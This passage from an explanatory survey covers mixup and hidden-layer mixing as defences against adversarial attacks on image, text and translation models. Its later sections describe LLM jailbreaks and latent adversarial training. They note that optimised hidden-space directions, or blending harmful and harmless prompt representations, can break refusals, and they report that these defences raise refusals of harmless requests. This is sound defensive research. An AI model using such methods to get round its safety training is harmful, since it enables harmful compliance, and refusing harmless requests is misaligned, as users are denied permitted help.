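With their settings, the average mostly reflects the last ten or so passes through CIFAR-10. It behaves somewhat like an ensemble of recent versions of the network, and works best when those versions are all good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes the average less effective because the later versions get steadily worse. Mixup and CutMix both prevented this decline, so the average combined better versions.

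Mixing improved robustness over random cropping, the usual augmentation, only when combined with weight averaging. Without averaging, mixup's robust accuracy peaked lower than cropping's. With averaging, a wide 28-layer network was 0.9 points more robust with mixup than with cropping, and 3.1 points more robust with CutMix. These figures come from a strong test that combines two of AutoAttack's attacks with a third that targets each wrong class. The study's best CIFAR-10 network, trained with CutMix, reached 60.1% robust accuracy, 2.9 points above the previous record for training without extra data.

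Rebuffi and colleagues attribute mixup's smaller gain to underfitting. The four methods that did better all cover or replace part of the image and leave most pixels unchanged, whereas mixup blends every pixel with another image. Adversarial training is already hard for a network to fit, and strong blending may make it too hard.

Extra data reduces the need for any of these remedies. In the same study, robust overfitting disappeared when 500,000 more images were added. Some training methods still include mixing, however. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks on leading defences, lists mixup and CutMix among the augmentations in recent adversarial training, alongside large-scale pretraining and changes to the architecture. When these techniques are combined, a network's overall robustness doesn't show how much mixing contributed.

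## Text classifiers and language models

Nearly all the tests so far used images, whose pixel values are easy to average. Words can't be averaged this way, because a computer stores each word as a position in a vocabulary, and the entry halfway between "film" and "dull" is an unrelated word. Mixing for text therefore has to average either embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words) or the hidden representations in a later layer, whereas attackers can only change the words themselves.

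Mixing alone made some text classifiers harder to fool, and it helped much more when combined with adversarial examples. For large language models, the main defence that acts on hidden representations doesn't mix examples.

### Attacks that replace words

In the usual threat model, which *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) sets out formally, the attacker may replace any word with any member of that word's set of permitted substitutes. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) fills each set with a limited number of near-synonyms and measures the size of an attack by the share of words it replaces. Even a 20-word sentence with four substitutes for each word has $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion.

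The theory for images concerns attacks that move the input a very short distance. Replacing a word moves its embedding to another word's, which may be far outside any radius the theory covers. The distance between the original and altered texts can also grow inside the network. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) assumes that two texts with nearly the same words can have very different hidden representations. Hidden-layer mixing does not directly prevent this, because it constrains only the layers above the mixing point.

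### Averaging two sentences

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, tried two ways of mixing sentences of different lengths. The first pads the shorter sentence with zeros and then averages the embeddings position by position. Suppose "too slow" has a weight of 0.7 and "I loved every minute" has a weight of 0.3:

| Position | Mixed embedding |
|---|---|
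| 1 | 70% "too" + 30% "I" |
| 2 | 70% "slow" + 30% "loved" |
| 3 | 30% "every" |
| 4 | 30% "minute" |

The label is 70% negative and 30% positive. Words in the same position are usually unrelated, so the result doesn't resemble any real sentence. The second way avoids this problem by running each sentence through the network to get one fixed-length list of numbers, then averaging those lists just before the final layer.

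Word-level and sentence-level mixing worked about equally well. For a convolutional network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, word-level mixing raised accuracy from 75.5% to 78.0%, and sentence-level mixing raised it to 77.9%. But on another sentiment dataset, with random embeddings kept fixed during training, both versions lowered accuracy from 80.4% to about 77.5%. Guo and his co-authors did not test any attacks.

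Sentence-level mixing worked, which is a little surprising because mixing only in deep layers did not improve the image networks of Verma and colleagues. The text networks were much shallower, which may explain the difference.

Chen, Yang and Yang (*MixText*, 2020) applied manifold mixup to BERT, a 12-layer language model often adapted to classification. Their method, TMix, averages the hidden representations of two texts at layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random for each batch. They picked these layers because earlier research had found both syntactic and semantic information in them. They also replaced the mixing weight $\lambda$ with the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so that the first text always supplies at least half of the mixture. For random pairs from a single dataset, this makes no difference overall, because each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. It matters only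 if the two texts come from different sources, such as labelled and unlabelled data.

Jin and colleagues describe another mixup variant, which gives each dimension of each word's embedding its own mixing weight and learns how to mix the labels.

### What a mixed sentence means

People can look at a blend of two images and judge whether its label makes sense, but they cannot do this with a mixed sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers. To make such mixtures readable, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, trained a small adaptor that lets a large language model, Llama 3 8B, turn BERT's sentence embeddings back into sentences. They then used it on mixed embeddings of questions from a dataset with six question types.

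One equal mixture of "What is the Milky Way?", which asks for a description, and "What year was Mercury discovered?", which asks for a number, was decoded as "What is the name of this planet?". That question asks for an entity, so it belongs to neither class. This text counterpart of manifold intrusion also occurred with a mixing weight of 0.9, although in a check of 100 decoded sentences, wrong labels became less common as one sentence's share increased.

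These examples probably overstate the problem. The language model always writes an ordinary question, which almost always has a single type, so any soft label will tend to look wrong. A classifier trained with mixup also receives only the mixed embedding, not the decoded question. Mixtures that decode to a third class are better evidence of a conflict.

Plain mixup helped mainly when labels were scarce. The table shows BERT's accuracy on three datasets, averaged over ten runs. The full training sets have about 5,000 examples each.

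| Dataset | One example per class, ordinary | One example per class, mixup | Full training set, ordinary | Full training set, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (topics) | 47.7% | 51.6% | 69.1% | 67.9% |
| TREC (question types) | 36.8% | 37.7% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| AG News (news topics) | 70.1% | 76.4% | 90.0% | 89.0% |

Kong and colleagues also trained classifiers on the decoded sentences. Labels assigned by the language model gave higher accuracy than mixed labels at every mixing weight they tried. They did not test the classifiers' robustness to attacks.

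### Separating mixing from adversarial examples

The most informative attack tests come from Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, who trained classifiers with mixing alone, with adversarial examples alone and with both. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and news stories (AG News). The combined method has four steps:

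1. Fine-tune a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Attack it on some of the training texts, and save the altered texts that fool it, with their original labels.
3. Train a new classifier on the original and altered texts together.
4. During this training, also mix random pairs from the combined set at layer 7, 9 or 12, and add the loss on the mixtures.

The attacks, PWWS and TextFooler, use the classifier's predictions but not its gradients, and replace words with synonyms until the prediction changes. Si and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against every defended classifier. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under attack when the mixing averaged the hidden representations of every word.

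| Dataset and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial examples only | Mixing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PWWS | 28.4% | 25.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 5.4% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 13.8% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 28.1% | 24.8% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 6.4% | 12.5% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| AG News, PWWS | 47.5% | 67.0% | 45.7% | 69.7% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 25.5% | 44.6% | 26.6% | 56.3% |
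| Average | 23.5% | 30.6% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

On average, adversarial examples alone added about 7 points, mixing alone about 6, and the combination 23, so the two seem to reinforce each other. This may be because the saved adversarial texts cover only a tiny part of the possible substitutions, and mixing them with other texts spreads their influence over more of the hidden space. Clean accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every case.

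The benefit of mixing alone varied widely. It added about 15 points on IMDB but almost nothing on AG News, where it slightly lowered accuracy under PWWS. For BERT on IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler was 1.6% with ordinary training and 0% with mixing alone.

These gains are larger than those from mixing alone against PGD on images, but the evidence is weaker. Both attacks search one substitution at a time, so a higher score may mean only that the search got harder. Si and colleagues did not try an attack designed for their defence. The classifiers trained on adversarial examples were tested with the same attack that generated those examples. The IMDB test had only 488 reviews.

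The results may also understate the defence's benefit. PWWS replaced an average of 37% of the words in IMDB reviews to attack ordinary RoBERTa, but 60% to attack the version trained with mixing and adversarial examples. A review with that many replacements may no longer express the same opinion, so some of the attacks counted as successful may not be genuine adversarial examples.

Generating new attacks for each classifier was essential, because a saved set of attacks can make a useless defence look effective. Many earlier studies had tested every defence on one set of adversarial texts made against the original classifier. When Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB again, changing only the random seed, the new classifier scored 76.6% on the saved TextFooler examples but 1.6% on fresh ones.

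Si and colleagues found that regenerating the adversarial examples during each pass through the training data reduced robustness. For a version of RoBERTa that mixed one summary representation per text, accuracy on SST-2 under the PWWS attack fell from 41.9% to 28.8%. They suspect that examples made against a half-trained classifier are too easy. Adversarial training for images, by contrast, attacks the current network at every step.

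A follow-up, *Adapters Mixup* (2024), mixes sets of fine-tuned weights instead of examples. It also notes that when mixup blends clean texts with adversarial ones, the mixing weight sets where training falls between ordinary training and training only on adversarial examples.

### Hidden-layer mixing in translation

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Manifold Adversarial Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, separated the same two ingredients in translation models. The adversarial part moves the hidden representations a random distance along the gradient of the loss. The mixing part averages the hidden representations of two sentence pairs in both the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and the decoder, which writes the translation. The model learns to match the average of its two sets of word predictions. The table gives average BLEU scores over five Chinese–English and two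 English–French test sets. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Chinese–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3 | 39.3 |
| Word-embedding mixing | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Hidden-layer mixing | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| Hidden-layer adversarial perturbations | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| Hidden-layer mixing and perturbations | 47.5 | 43.1 |

Mixing alone accounted for most of the improvement, and hidden-layer mixing did slightly better than mixing word embeddings. The best results came from choosing at random whether to mix at the word embeddings or at one of the first three layers. Allowing mixing in deeper layers lowered the score by up to about a point, much as it did in image networks.

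The study presents these gains as better robustness, but all the test sets contain ordinary sentences. The scores show that mixing improved translation quality, but they don't measure robustness to attacks.

### Searching for the worst hidden representation

Large language models write text instead of choosing a class, and developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Latent adversarial training tries to prevent this by perturbing the model's hidden representations during training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) states a common version of the objective. With $g_k$ for the layers up to the perturbation and $f_k$ for the layers after it, as in manifold mixup, it is

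$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \; \Big[ \ell\big(f_k(g_k(x) + \delta),\, y_{\text{safe}}\big) - \ell\big(f_k(g_k(x) + \delta),\, y_{\text{harm}}\big) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y_{\text{safe}}$ is a harmless response and $y_{\text{harm}}$ is a harmful one. The inner search finds the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmless response least likely relative to the harmful one. The outer step trains the model to give the harmless response despite the perturbation. In that study, the search used 16 steps of projected gradient descent to perturb the word embeddings and three later layers.

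Latent adversarial training applies adversarial training to a network's hidden layers instead of its input. Like manifold mixup, it trains the network on altered hidden representations, but for a different purpose. Manifold mixup moves a representation towards that of a random other example and changes the label to match, while latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit and keeps the target fixed.

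In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that random directions in a model's hidden space rarely broke its refusals, while optimised directions often did. Training on random moves would therefore rarely expose the model to the failures the defence is meant to correct. Random noise does little to protect image classifiers for the same reason.

Their method optimises many directions at once, so that each has a large, distinct effect on a deeper layer. They compared it with the usual version, which aims at one fixed harmful response. The table shows each model's average score for harmful compliance over seven kinds of jailbreak (lower is better) and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refused.

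| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one fixed target | 10.2 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, many directions | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, one fixed target | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, many directions | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B, one fixed target | 12.7 | 4.7% |
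| Mistral 7B, many directions | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Both versions made jailbreaks much less effective but caused more unnecessary refusals. The training data included other prompts from the benchmark that measured those refusals, so unnecessary refusals could be more common on unfamiliar requests. All three models are also small and fairly old by 2026 standards.

### Other methods with "mixing" in the name

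*MIXAT* (2025) describes a defence, MixAT, that mixes kinds of attack rather than pairs of examples. It rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase and adds an optimised perturbation to the paraphrase's embeddings. Its parameter α is the share of training batches that start from paraphrases instead of plain requests, and is unrelated to the α of mixup's Beta distribution.

The study also gives a less favourable picture of latent adversarial training. It counts a harmful request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, which is a stricter test than an average over attacks. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

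| Defence | Harmful requests broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Latent adversarial training, published model | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Latent adversarial training, retrained | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases and perturbations in separate batches | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |

Attacks broke MixAT on the fewest harmful requests, but it also refused most harmless ones. The researchers could not reproduce the published model's robustness with the public training code. The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the 12.5-point gap between MixAT and the version with separate batches is a difference of five requests.

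In refusal training, "mixing" can also mean alternating between two kinds of prompt. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) added one harmless prompt, written to look like a jailbreak, for every harmful prompt, without averaging any prompts or representations. This cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on two sets of such harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but the success rate of real jailbreaks on one benchmark rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

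### Mixup in safety training

There are few published tests of mixup in safety classifiers, and there seem to be none in refusal training. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) ran the closest test in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. They trained BERT to detect toxic comments and tried to stop it from relying on shortcuts, such as treating a comment as harmless because it contains a word common in harmless comments. Their method averages the hidden representation of a typical comment only with that of an atypical comment of the same class, so the label never changes, whereas mixup usually changes it.

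Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the groups of comments where shortcuts fail from 63.5% to 73.9%, while average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.7%. Avoiding shortcuts could make a classifier harder to fool, but nobody attacked these classifiers, so the results don't show whether it did.

In refusal training, it is also unclear what a model should learn from a blend of a harmful request and a harmless one. A classifier can reasonably predict 70% cat and 30% dog, but a response that is 70% refusal and 30% compliance is not a sensible goal. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) also found that blending the hidden representations of harmful and harmless prompts can weaken a model's refusals.
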